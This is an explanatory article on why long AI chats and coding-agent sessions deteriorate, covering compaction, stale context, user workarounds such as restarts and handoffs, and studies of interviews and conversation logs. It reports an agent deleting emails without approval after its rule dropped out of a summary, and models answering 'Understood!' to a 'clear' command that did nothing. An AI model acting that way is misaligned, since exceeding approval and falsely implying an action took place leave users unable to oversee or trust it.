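# How people keep long AI collaborations on track: user workarounds, the evidence for them, and what tools have adopted

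## Why long AI conversations go wrong and what users do about it

People use AI chat assistants for work that takes many messages, such as a thesis chapter or a grant application. Programmers also use AI coding agents, sometimes for days on one task, to edit files and run commands in a software project. Users of both complain that long conversations deteriorate. They say the assistant breaks a rule it followed an hour earlier, or returns to a plan they have dropped. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues quote a Reddit user who concluded that the best quality lasts for three to five responses "before you need to start over".

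Users have responded by opening new chats, carrying summaries across, repeating their instructions and keeping notes in a separate document. These are folk practices, meaning habits that users worked out themselves and the tool's designers didn't provide for. Most folk practices make sense once you know how a chat program feeds text to a model.

### What the model receives at each turn

A language model keeps nothing of a conversation between one reply and the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that they must always send the full history. So the chat program stores the transcript (the full record of user and assistant messages in a session) and normally sends it to the model again at every turn. A session is one continuous conversation, from when the user opens it until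 they leave or clear it. The assistant can refer to message 3 at message 30 because the program has just sent it message 3 again, along with everything since.

This makes long conversations surprisingly heavy. Models measure text in tokens, units a little shorter than a word: Ask Sage's *Platform Guide*, a software vendor's manual, puts 1,000 words at about 1,300 tokens. Suppose that each exchange, one message and its reply, adds 500 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words. Counting the new reply as well, turn 1 involves 500 tokens, turn 2 involves 1,000, and turn 40 involves 20,000. The forty turns together come to

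500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 500 × 820 = 410,000 tokens,

although the conversation itself contains only 20,000. For *n* turns the total is 500 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so a conversation twice as long costs roughly four times as much to process. OpenAI bills developers for all the earlier tokens as input even when its own servers store the conversation.

The context window limits how much text a model can take into account when it writes its next reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares it to "working memory". The user's messages share the space with standing instructions, uploaded documents, search results and the reply itself. Providers can cache repeated text and charge less for it, but the cached text still takes up space.

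Context windows have grown a great deal. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages, and the company's newest models accept a million tokens. The 20,000 tokens in the example would fill 2% of a million-token window. At about turn 32, the example would have overflowed the 16,000-token window that OpenAI gave free users of its fast GPT-5.5 model. Coding agents can still fill the largest windows, because every file they open and every test they run adds text to the transcript.

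AI conversations can also deteriorate well before they run out of space. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) cites an average drop of 39% that Laban and colleagues measured in exchanges of only about eight turns.

### Compaction

When a transcript approaches the limit, the program has to shorten it or stop. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first. Many programs now use compaction, which replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary.

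Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes the process in one coding agent, Pi. The program leaves the most recent messages unchanged, by default about 20,000 tokens, or 5 to 20 turns. It sends everything earlier to a model in a separate request for a structured summary, with sections for the goal, the progress so far and the key decisions. Each later request contains the standing instructions, the summary, the recent messages and the user's new message. Earendil compares a good summary to the briefing that one shift gives the next.

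The change is easy to miss. In Anthropic's chat app, a user may occasionally notice Claude "organizing its thoughts" while the app summarises earlier messages. The app stores the full history, which Claude can consult, but the model no longer automatically receives every word of it.

### Three troubles that users call forgetting

Users tend to describe any lapse in a long conversation as forgetting, but they use the word for three different faults, and a fix for one may not help with another.

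Some long conversations go wrong because an instruction has dropped out of the text the model receives. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to an email inbox and asked it to suggest deletions, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. After compaction, a scripted message told it to carry on, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30.

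Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined real coding-agent sessions and found that compaction summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Their explanation is that an agent can recover its progress by re-reading its files, whereas a rule the user typed into the chat may exist nowhere else.

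**Models sometimes ignore text that is in their context.** When Wang and colleagues repeated the lost rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved email deletions fell from 30 to 13. The rule was in the model's context in all 13 of those sessions.

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether models break rules they can still state. Each conversation opened with a lasting rule, such as that every answer must have exactly three bullet points, followed by questions that invited longer answers. At a chosen turn, the researchers split the conversation into two copies, then asked the next question in one and asked the model to state the rule in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model broke the rule in the first copy but could state it in the second. Failures were fairly rare, and a single weak model accounted for many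 of them. Across all seven models, answers satisfied both the rule and the request about 90% of the time, at both turn 3 and turn 12. The number of rules may matter more than the number of turns. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark with conversations of up to 50 turns, accuracy dropped noticeably whenever the user added new rules.

**Context pollution** is outdated, mistaken or irrelevant text in the transcript that continues to influence later replies. Correcting a mistake doesn't remove it from the transcript, so the model receives both the mistake and the correction at the next turn. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for Ireland's GDP in 2021, then asks about its largest categories, then explains that they meant Iceland, and then that they meant 2022. By the end of the sample conversation, 56% of the tokens were obsolete.

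Much of that text comes from the assistant. Huang and colleagues describe a user who had code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, and asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from its UMAP code, but wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed from its context. The researchers used a language model to classify replies in 150 real conversations and checked a subset by hand. They found this kind of pollution from earlier replies in 14.3% of replies and 39.3% of conversations. The most common type was "intent override", in which the model keeps to its earlier approach despite a new instruction. When they replaced the assistant's earlier messages with unrelated text of equal length, the pollution disappeared in every case they retested. Some of those errors might have disappeared on any second attempt, but the result is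 evidence against length alone as the cause.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) measured models' internal states after a user changed a detail such as a booking. The measurements recovered the old value 87% to 90% of the time and the new one 89% to 94%, where guessing would give 50%. Both values remain available to the model, which has to use the right one. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to do so "stale binding". Strong models now handle simple updates. GPT-5, for example, gave the current value on all 36 prompts that also contained 256 old ones. But strong models still make many errors when the history is complicated. On warehouse and software logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given only the current state.

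### The practices

The table matches each folk practice to the trouble that users hope it will cure.

| Practice | What the user does | Trouble it is meant to cure |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Opens a new session to continue the same task | Stale text that the model still follows |
| Handoff | Carries a summary or document from the old session into a new one | Text that would otherwise drop out at a restart |
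| Restating | Repeats a rule or requirement the AI has already received | Text that has dropped out or that the model ignores |
| Splitting work across sessions | Gives each part of a project its own session | Text from one part influencing another; a window that fills too soon |
| Notes and rules files | Keeps decisions and standing instructions outside the chat | Text that drops out at compaction or between sessions |
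| Repeat-back check | Asks the AI what it remembers or which rules it is following | Detects text that has dropped out, but cures nothing by itself |

The table omits the most ordinary response to a mistake, sending a correction, because that is how chat is supposed to work. A correction is quick, but it leaves the mistake in the transcript. In Barry and Hines's study of 17 people, most of them technology professionals, 16 said they sent corrections and four said they started a new chat.

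A restart removes the mistake, but also the rest of the conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* points out that drafts and decisions may exist only in the assistant's messages, and that later requests such as "sharpen sentence 2" make no sense without them. The handoff is meant to reduce this loss. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, describes a version for ordinary users, in which they ask the old chat for a summary and a starter prompt, then paste both into a new one. It warns that some of the subtler context may be lost.

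Programmers often keep their notes in a rules file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which is a text file of standing instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. The file carries rules over between sessions but does not guarantee that the model will follow them. Anthropic describes the contents as "context rather than enforced configuration" and warns that longer files reduce adherence.

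### An invented project in sixty messages

Ines, an invented user, is writing a grant application for her village library. In message 1, she gives the assistant four rules: plain English, at most 2,000 words, all prices without sales tax, and no change to the budget table unless she approves it. At message 12, the assistant's draft includes sales tax in its prices. The rule is still in the transcript, but the model didn't follow it, so she repeats it (restating).

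The plan at this stage is to build an extension. At message 18, Ines says the trustees have decided to refurbish the reading room instead. In the next draft, the assistant still asks for money for planning permission, and in the draft at message 23 it promises a larger building. It took both ideas from its own earlier drafts. At message 25, Ines asks for a summary of the decisions so far, deletes two lines about the extension from it (handoff), and pastes the rest into a new session (restart). The extension does not come up again, but she has to go back to the old chat for a paragraph she liked on the library's history.

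At message 31, Ines opens a separate session to compare furniture prices, so that rejected quotes don't end up in the application (splitting). She has also pasted several long council reports into the drafting session, and at message 40 the program compacts that session into a summary that keeps her goal but omits her rule about asking before changing the budget table. The next draft changes the table without asking. Ines now writes her four rules and the main decisions in a document on her computer and attaches it to the session (notes outside the chat).

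At message 52, before the final revision, she does a repeat-back check by asking the assistant which rules it is following. It lists all four correctly, but its next draft runs to 2,300 words. She notices that the draft is too long only because she counts the words. She cuts it herself and spends the remaining messages on a covering letter.

### Workarounds and oversight

Ines spent many of her sixty messages on oversight, which means being able to see what an AI system is acting on, check its work, and correct or stop it. She could not directly see what the model was working from, so she asked it. It gave her an accurate list, but she still could not tell whether the next draft would comply. She could check the work itself by counting the words, but she had to leave the conversation to correct the abandoned plan at its source.

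A workaround can be a sign that a tool lacks a function, since people seldom go to trouble over something a tool already does for them, but it may also rest on a false belief. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to earlier conversations as if the model could read them. Interviewees in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) made the opposite mistake. They believed that an assistant's memory never outlasts a chat, which leads users to open new chats to "reset" a model stuck on a flawed instruction. If the product carries memories from one chat to the next, the flawed instruction may carry over too. In other cases the function exists and people do not use it. ChatGPT and Claude let users edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, yet only six of Barry and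 Hines's 17 participants said that they edited messages directly. People can also keep a workaround out of habit after the original problem is gone, as when someone who learned to restart chats with a 16,000-token window still does so with a million-token window. The case for a missing function is stronger when tests confirm that the problem occurs, the product offers no other remedy, and people give up the workaround once a tool does the job for them.

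## What users report in interviews and surveys

Users, like models, can lose track of a long conversation, and many describe this when researchers ask about their habits. Some keep a separate document because they can't find a good answer again, and others open a new chat because they no longer know which version they are working on. Complaints that the model ignores instructions or contradicts itself come mostly from programmers and people who use chatbots for fiction, companionship or advice.

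### Keeping track of a long chat

Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Space*, studied eight expert users before building CanvasConvo, a chat program that also displays a conversation as a branching map. Five were software developers and three were user-interface researchers. All had used AI chat at work for at least six months, in ten or more sessions a week. They described their usual way of working and moments when it broke down, sketched an ideal tool and reacted to early design ideas. Some took part in person or remotely, and others replied in writing.

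Six of the eight participants kept outputs they wanted to save in separate documents, in programs such as Word, Google Docs or Notion, because earlier material scrolled out of view. One couldn't find a perfect piece of code from about 20 messages earlier, and sometimes had the model write such things again. Another had to re-read the whole conversation after an hour away from it. A third said they spent half their time scrolling up to look for a file they had just uploaded.

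These users kept notes outside the chat mainly so that they could find things themselves. Their complaints don't imply that the model had forgotten anything. The code was still in the transcript, and the model may well have been able to use it. A larger context window would not help these users much, but a better search function or a place to pin good answers might.

Six participants were also frustrated that they could only accept an answer as it stood or have the model produce a new one. One asked for a change to the third paragraph of an essay and got a different version of the whole essay. Another wrote long prompts that listed the paragraphs to leave alone. A third avoided asking for changes to a text that was 90% right, for fear of losing the good part. Seven of the eight participants edited outputs by hand instead. One of them also copied single paragraphs into new chats, revised them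 there and put the text back together afterwards, so that the model couldn't change the other paragraphs.

Seven of the eight participants had trouble trying out an alternative without losing their context or cluttering it. Moving to a new chat meant copying everything across, which one participant called a "five-minute tax" on every new idea. Staying in the same chat was quicker but confusing. Another participant said their chat looked like "a graveyard of half-finished ideas" and that they could not tell which approach was current.

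To work around this, one participant kept 15 to 20 ChatGPT tabs open at any time, each for a different line of exploration. Another put two browser tabs side by side to compare answers. A third typed "BRANCH:" markers into the chat to show where a new line began. Amin and colleagues consider the markers fragile because the user still has to remember which messages belong to which branch. The markers may help the user follow the chat, but they may not improve the model's next reply much, because the abandoned branches stay in the transcript.

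### One long thread or several

Another 24 people, none from the first group, answered a questionnaire before trying CanvasConvo. Amin and colleagues recruited them through institutional mailing lists and word of mouth. They were aged 21 to 54, with an average of about 29, and included students, researchers and software engineers. The paper quotes their answers about existing habits without tallying them, so they show a range of habits but not how common each is.

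Many of these people normally worked in one thread that kept growing. One said they would fill it with "so much unnecessary paths" that they eventually had to restart. Another compared it to going down a rabbit hole and not knowing how they had got there. People in this group too often complained that earlier answers were hard to find.

Others divided their work. One participant asked for a plan of a complex task in one chat, then started a new chat for each part. They also kept notes outside the chat "to avoid unnecessary context", which suggests they considered what the model would receive as well as what they could find themselves. Another participant split tasks to get a better overview of the whole, and a third split them only if the topic allowed it.

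A single thread gives the model all the context, but it becomes hard for a person to read. Separate threads are easier to read, but each one starts without the decisions made in the others. This matters little when the parts are independent, but a user who drafts chapters of the same argument in two chats has to repeat every change of mind in the other chat.

One participant complained that there was no true undo or branching function and that users often had to start over. They may have used a program without branching, or never found the function in ChatGPT or Claude.

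### How people correct a chatbot

Barry and Hines asked 17 participants what they do when they want to change something they have already told a chatbot. Participants could choose more than one method, and they answered before trying Barry and Hines's prototype. Nine were researchers, four worked in data science or machine learning, two were software developers, one was a lecturer, and one worked in business or management. Nine of the 17 used chatbots several times a day.

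| What they do | Participants (of 17) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Send a follow-up message with the correction | 16 | 94.1% |
| Copy the earlier prompt, change it and send it again | 12 | 70.6% |
| Edit the earlier message directly, where the program allows it | 6 | 35.3% |
| Start a completely new chat | 4 | 23.5% |
| Usually don't correct earlier messages | 1 | 5.9% |

Most of the group copied and resent prompts, although this is the least discussed of these habits. Its advantage over a short correction such as "I meant Iceland" is that the model gets the whole current request in one message and doesn't have to combine several. But if the user sends the new version in the same chat, the old one stays there too, so the habit is closer to restating the request than to restarting the chat.

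Some of the 11 people who didn't edit their messages may have had no way to change the one they had in mind. According to Barry and Hines, Gemini let users edit only their most recent message, and 16 of the 17 people named Gemini among the chatbots they knew best or used most, while 12 named ChatGPT and three named Claude. The figure for editing is therefore weak evidence that people ignore a function they already have.

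The figure for new chats comes from a question about changes to the user's own earlier input, so someone who restarts because the assistant has become confused, or because the conversation has grown too long, might reasonably have left that box empty. The answers also don't show how often anyone used each method, so a person who starts a new chat twice a year counts the same as one who does it every afternoon.

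In this group, one person said they always or almost always felt the need to change an earlier message, six said frequently, eight said sometimes, and two said never.

### Developers and coding agents

Programmers have more to keep track of than chat users, because a coding agent may work from the conversation, rules files and notes it saved by itself in earlier sessions. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 12 developers from industry and academia, who regularly used coding agents on several projects, how they manage these sources. The researchers were preparing to build a tool of the same name for controlling what a coding agent remembers.

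Before the meeting, each developer sent in a recent project with its conversation logs and rules files. The meeting lasted about an hour and began with 15 minutes of questions about working habits. For the next half hour, the developer and a researcher went through the logs, the files and the agent's saved memory, looking for moments when the developer could not see or control what the agent remembered. They spent the last 15 minutes discussing what the developer would like a tool to do.

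| What the developers reported | Number (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Used a handoff skill or re-explained the project by hand in a new session | 5 |
| Asked the agent to repeat back what it remembered | 7 |
| Could not see which stored items the agent had selected for a turn | 9 |
| Looked at the agent's memory only when results went wrong | 10 |
| Rarely read their rules files in full and could not confirm which rules the agent followed | 11 |
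| Could not tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a stored item | 11 |
| Could not see which memory the agent was following while it worked | 12 |

A handoff skill is a saved procedure that the developer starts with a command such as "/handoff", after which the agent writes a document for the next session. Zhang and colleagues group its users with developers who re-explained their projects by hand, so it's unclear how many of the five used each method. Neither method was popular; one developer complained that handoff documents "dump everything in there", and another found it tiring to keep explaining the same background. After some days away from a project, the developers also forgot specific agreements they had made with the agent, so a good handoff would have to remind the person as well as inform the model.

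The seven who used repeat-back checks wanted to know whether the agent had the right context, but they had no independent way to check that its list was complete. A correct answer is also limited evidence about what the agent will do next, since Zhu and Yuan found that models could usually state a rule they had just broken. One of the 12 developers had a similar experience after asking the agent why a reply had ignored something they had set up. The agent apologised and promised to fix the problem, then made the same mistake again. The developer could only repeat the rule in the next prompt and hope the agent would follow it.

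None of the 12 developers maintained the agent's memory continuously, because their main aim was to finish the current task. Ten rarely read the generated code line by line and inspected it only when something went wrong. This catches only visible failures. If an agent edits a file it was told to leave alone and the program still runs, the developer may not find out for a long time.

During a joint walk-through of the files, one developer opened the memory list of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found over a thousand lines, many of them details of how past tasks had run. An interview alone would have missed this, since 11 of the 12 participants rarely inspected individual entries and few could have described such a list from memory.

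Ten of the developers also typically copied context documents from one project to another with little revision and assumed that the agent would interpret them correctly. The agent often behaved unexpectedly as a result. A handoff can therefore bring context pollution into a new session, although many people restart to get rid of it.

These developers' requests differed somewhat from their behavior. All 12 wanted the agent to ask for confirmation before it wrote anything to memory, and wanted to view and edit the memory it was using. Yet none of them kept their existing memory in order, and seven had already tried similar memory tools and found them hard to fit into their work. Asking for these controls in an interview is easy, but approving every new memory takes time in every session. Zhang and colleagues' later test of their tool with other developers is better evidence of whether people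 will do that work.

### Fiction, companionship and study

People who write stories with a chatbot or confide in one may spend as many hours in a conversation as programmers do, but they have no tests to run and often no finished product to inspect. For *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Danisan (2026) interviewed 12 frequent users about what they do when a chatbot forgets. Eight mainly used ChatGPT and four used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. They used chatbots for fiction, companionship, homework and practical advice. The interviews, nine by call and three by text chat, took place in July and August 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

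Eleven of the 12 participants described at least one case of forgetting. This doesn't show how common forgetting is, because Danisan had looked for people with a memorable experience of it. One participant used Character.AI to continue an online series that had no new episodes, and the chatbot gave a blonde character brown hair. In another conversation, a character denied that it had ever been to the park where the story began.

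A ChatGPT user described a small car crash and asked for a letter about it. The model kept writing from the other driver's point of view, even after the user repeated who was who. The user called this a memory failure, but the facts were very probably still in the model's context because the user had just sent them again, so it looks more like the model failed to use them. Danisan accepted the participants' own descriptions of forgetting and did not investigate the technical cause.

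On Character.AI, earlier text may really have dropped out of the context window. Danisan cites a user's estimate that the free version's window held about 3,000 tokens. If that is right and each exchange adds 500 tokens, the window would be full after six exchanges.

Several participants' workarounds resemble those of office workers and programmers. One, who had talked to a single character for at least 30 hours and relied on it heavily for support, prompted its memory with phrases such as "let me remind you". Another combined restarting with restating by opening a new chat, giving ChatGPT the material again and asking it to make the text clear. A third condensed old chat logs into bullet points to carry over, writing the summary themselves instead of asking the model for one. One Character.AI user found pinned messages and the service's memory section very helpful.

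When a story went wrong, two people who used chatbots for fiction preferred to steer the scene somewhere better with a line of dialogue or a change of subject rather than point out the mistake. One of them compared this to choosing a dialogue option in a game. Steering avoids the interruption of an explicit correction, but it leaves the contradiction in the transcript. Another participant insisted on their own version of events until the character agreed, and abandoned the character if that failed.

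A chatbot's forgetting also changed how much some people were willing to tell it. Three participants became less open or gave fewer details, which may spare them some disappointment but also gives the model less information. Two others remained just as open or became more so, and one didn't mind repeating information because the chatbot was "just a robot".

When people use AI for company, reminding it of a forgotten fact may restore the fact but not what they valued. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companion users, quotes a participant who felt more immersed when the character remembered something unprompted. A user who has to supply the memory first can't have that experience. The paper also describes a companion that kept returning to details of a painful experience the participant had tried to move on from. Two others discussed inspecting, changing or deleting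 stored memories. The paper makes no claim about how common these experiences are.

Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing Emotional Support*, gave 22 people with moderate to high social loneliness a website for building their own chatbots. The participants used it for seven to ten days, then took part in interviews and design exercises. They wanted to manage past conversations and adjust what a chatbot remembered. Because the researchers supplied the website, the study is better evidence of what people want after a week of regular use than of the workarounds they invent.

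### When the product remembers by itself

Some chat programs now save details from one conversation and use them in later ones. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* liked having to repeat themselves less, especially on long or complex tasks. They were generally happy for the model to remember harmless details of their work, but they started keeping sensitive information out of the chat altogether.

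Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds about the program's memory feature. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial AI agents, apparently lists the same study under the title *Relational gains, privacy strains*. Chen and colleagues' participants thought of ChatGPT's memory as detailed, accurate and unable to forget, which is nearly the opposite of what Danisan heard. Both groups may be right, because saving facts between sessions and following the text of the current one are separate processes. A program can keep a fact about someone's family for months and still fail to follow an instruction from ten messages ago.

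Most of the 20 were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT had remembered about them, and they wanted the feature to be easier to see and control. In a study of 2,050 memory entries from 80 users, reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request, which makes the surprise understandable. Those entries came from the older GPT-4o model, so the proportion may have changed. Still, people can hardly correct a list that they didn't write and have never read. The developer who found a thousand lines in Codex was in much the same position.

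### How far the reports can be trusted

The samples are very small. Six of the eight experts (75%) in the CanvasConvo study kept separate documents. If the eight had been a random sample of all expert users, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 41% to 93%. On the same assumption, the interval for the 23.5% of Barry and Hines's participants who start new chats is about 10% to 47%. These intervals understate the uncertainty because none of the samples was random.

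Most participants were also unusually experienced. Someone with ten sessions a week has had time and good reason to invent a workaround, while a beginner with the same trouble may accept a poor answer or stop using the program. Danisan recruited largely through Reddit communities for chatbot users and points out that people who had given up on chatbots were probably underrepresented. Even highly active users were hard to recruit. After Danisan wrote to over 30 of them, one posted the message publicly and asked whether it was a scam, and the post received more than 660 upvotes.

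Counts from loosely structured interviews also need care, because a participant who uses a handoff every day may never mention it unless asked. The count of five developers who reported handoffs or re-explaining is therefore a minimum. Survey questions with fixed answers avoid this problem, but they can miss habits the researchers didn't think to list. Barry and Hines's list, for example, had no option for copying a summary into a new chat.

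These reports also rely on people's memories. Nobody timed the "five-minute tax" or measured how much of the day one participant spent scrolling. Such remarks show what annoys people but may well exaggerate it. The developers in the MemoSync study had their logs in front of them, which makes their accounts of particular incidents more reliable. Users are even less reliable about causes, as the car-crash letter suggests, because they can't tell a dropped instruction from an ignored one.

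The researchers' own plans probably influenced the answers too. Amin and colleagues wanted to build a branching interface and showed participants early design ideas, and they heard a lot about branches. Zhang and colleagues wanted to build a tool for controlling memory and asked developers to point out moments when they could not control it, and they heard a lot about memory. Amin and colleagues also report that many of their experts lacked the words for what they wanted until the researchers prompted them to reflect. Such prompting is useful in design work, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the diagnosis came from the users. One participant resisted the diagnosis, doubting that a second spatial layout would help when their code editor already had one.

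The reports are most convincing where researchers with different aims heard about the same habit. People in both CanvasConvo samples and in Danisan's interviews described keeping or condensing material outside the chat, although Danisan was not building a tool. Programmers, chat users and people who talk to invented characters all complained about having to explain everything again. Given this agreement, the habits are probably real and fairly widespread among heavy users, but we can't tell from it how often people rely on them.

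Other testimony is plentiful but often less systematic. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources on vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want and let a model write it. Of the 146 sources that dealt directly with the practice, only 58 were empirical studies or evaluations of tools. Another 45 were accounts of personal experience, and most of the rest were opinion pieces, conceptual papers or summaries of other work. The reviewers call for more research on what happens within sessions, which requires records of the conversations.

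## What logs of real conversations show

Logs record what people typed, including habits they would forget or not think to mention in an interview. Researchers have analysed several collections of thousands or hundreds of thousands of real conversations. Because these are too many to read, the researchers had language models label the text and checked small samples by hand. The results confirm that users frequently correct AI systems, and that programmers ask for planning documents and limit what the AI may do. They are much weaker evidence about restarts, because a restart involves two sessions and researchers usually study each session separately.

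### How chat users respond to trouble

The largest collection is 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, held during two weeks in April and May 2026. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed them in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic ran its own analysis software on the conversations and gave the Stanford University researchers only the sizes and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. A language model judged whether each conversation contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, and described how the user responded.

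Friction occurred in 49.7% of conversations, and in 78.7% of those the user tried to get past it. The most common response was repair, in which the user corrects a misunderstanding or supplies something missing. Users did this in 49.7% of the conversations with friction, or about a quarter of all conversations. They reworded or repeated their request in 22.3% and restarted in 0.8%, or roughly 1,000 conversations.

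Repair was productive 61.8% of the time, meaning that the friction led to clarification, learning or a better answer. This rose to 81.5% when users challenged the model's reasoning. Rewording was less successful, with unproductive outcomes in 19.8% of cases where the user changed only the language of the request. These figures don't show which response works best, because people choose a response to suit the problem. A user can correct a factual error in one sentence, but someone who keeps rephrasing a request may be asking for something the model can't do. The measure is also partly circular, since a user who corrects a misunderstanding has already clarified something.

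Much of this friction was unrelated to long conversations. For example, some users pasted in the text of a web page that the model couldn't open, and a new chat would not have helped them. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for the most serious, which means many users had little old text to get rid of.

### Restarts that the count leaves out

The 0.8% figure covers only people who started over within the same chat, for instance by telling the model to begin again. This is only a partial restart, because the earlier messages stay in the transcript. When someone opens a new chat instead, the old conversation stops and the new one appears to begin with a fresh request. Even if the random sample included both chats, the analysis would not connect them. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their figure may be too low for this reason.

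The method may also have missed some restarts within a chat. The shares for repair, rewording and restarting add up almost exactly to the 72.9% of cases in which users addressed the problem directly, which suggests that each conversation was counted in only one category. A user who sent three corrections before starting over may therefore appear only under repair.

In Barry and Hines's survey, 23.5% of participants said they start a new chat to change something they have told a chatbot. That is a share of people, while the 0.8% in the logs is a share of conversations, so the two could differ greatly even if the logs captured every restart. For example, if 23.5% of users restarted in one of every 20 conversations that ran into trouble, and the rest never did, restarts would appear in only about 1.2% of troubled conversations (0.235 × 0.05). The low figure in the logs therefore neither contradicts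 nor confirms what people reported in the survey.

Counting restarts properly requires following the same person from one chat to the next. This is partly possible in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models, because it includes a disguised version of each user's internet address. For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, researchers searched 11,429 WildChat conversations about Python programming for signs that users expected something the chatbot couldn't do. Among the 953 conversations they reviewed by hand, they found 32 groups of chats that came from the same address and opened with nearly the same message. They treated these as duplicates and removed 47 conversations, keeping only the earliest in each group.

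Some of those 47 were probably restarts, in which a person who disliked the first result opened a new chat and tried again. We can't use them to estimate how common restarts are, because the researchers had selected the 953 conversations for likely misconceptions. But this kind of data cleaning, though sensible for most purposes, can remove the evidence that a study of restarts would need.

### Users who typed "clear"

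In five of the WildChat conversations, the user tried to reset the chat with a command, usually by typing only the word "clear". The chatbot had no such command, but the model didn't tell the user this in any of the five conversations. When one user typed "clear" after fixing a bug, the model answered "Understood!" and offered more help. Another wrote "clear this page" while working on a program to collect data from a website, and the model suggested a Python function for clearing output from the screen.

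All five users continued in the same chat, usually with a new task. Some may have noticed that nothing had happened. Others may have believed that the model was starting over, although the program was still sending it the whole conversation. Those users would have had little reason to suspect that the old text had caused a later mistake.

Eight other conversations contained the opposite mistake, in which the user expected the model to remember an earlier chat. One user pasted in a script they had supposedly been working on together, then objected when the model asked about it: "no, i gave you the script already". Another explained that their laptop had died during a physics conversation, and the model offered to continue it, although it couldn't. The count excludes people who pasted the relevant part of an old chat into a new one, because they evidently knew that the model couldn't remember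 it.

The numbers are very small, and the automated search may have missed cases. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when the service ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may answer differently. Still, the conversations show that a model can appear to accept a command that the program never carries out.

### New sessions in programming projects

Logs from programming projects are more useful for studying restarts, because researchers can put a project's sessions in order. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,579 sessions by 899 developers who used Cursor or GitHub Copilot, two AI assistants that work inside a code editor. The developers had installed SpecStory, which saves each chat as a text file in the project's folder, and had published their projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model sorted their 74,998 messages into 20 types,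 such as pasting an error log or confirming that a step had worked. The longest session had 156 user messages, but 58% of sessions had three or fewer.

To find out which types of message tend to follow each other, the researchers used a measure called lift:

lift(*i* → *j*) = P(*j* | *i*) / P(*j*)

Here P(*j*) is the share of all messages that are type *j*, and P(*j* | *i*) is that share among messages immediately after type *i*. A lift of 1 means that type *j* is as common after type *i* as it is overall. Confirmations such as "works" made up 2.65% of all messages and had a lift of 6.08 after another confirmation, so about 16% of the messages that followed a confirmation were also confirmations (6.08 × 2.65%).

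The researchers then repeated the calculation across session boundaries, pairing the last message of each session with the first message of the next session in the same project and comparing the result with how sessions usually open. Developers tended to resume the type of activity they had ended with, but this pattern largely disappeared for messages that depend on a previous reply. The lift for repeated confirmations fell from 6.08 within sessions to nearly zero across them, and the lift for repeated complaints that a fix had failed, such as "still broken", fell from 5.19 to 1.19. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers used new sessions to refresh the context rather than to switch tasks.

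The conclusion that developers open new sessions to escape muddled conversations is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if they had other reasons. Corrections of the AI's output made up 8.40% of later messages but only 0.73% of opening messages. A developer who has just opened a session has no reply to confirm or correct, whether they wanted a fresh start, had finished work the night before, or had their editor crash.

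The evidence that the task continues is also indirect. The researchers paired sessions by their order in time, so the gap between two sessions might be a minute or a month, and a third of the projects had more than one contributor. Matching message types don't prove that the task is the same either, since a developer may end one session by pasting in an error log and open the next with a log from a different bug.

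Differences between projects can also produce a high lift. If developers on half of all projects began and ended 40% of their sessions by pasting in a log, and those on the other half never did, 20% of all sessions would open with a log. After a session that ended with one, the figure would be 40%, because the project must belong to the first half. The lift would be 2 even if no task continued from one session to the next. Pairing random sessions from the same project would show how much of the lift comes from these differences. Comparing lifts within sessions and across session boundaries doesn't rule them out.

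Tang and colleagues also state that the lift for repeating a message type stayed above 1 at session boundaries for all 20 types, which can't be right if the lift for confirmations fell to nearly zero.

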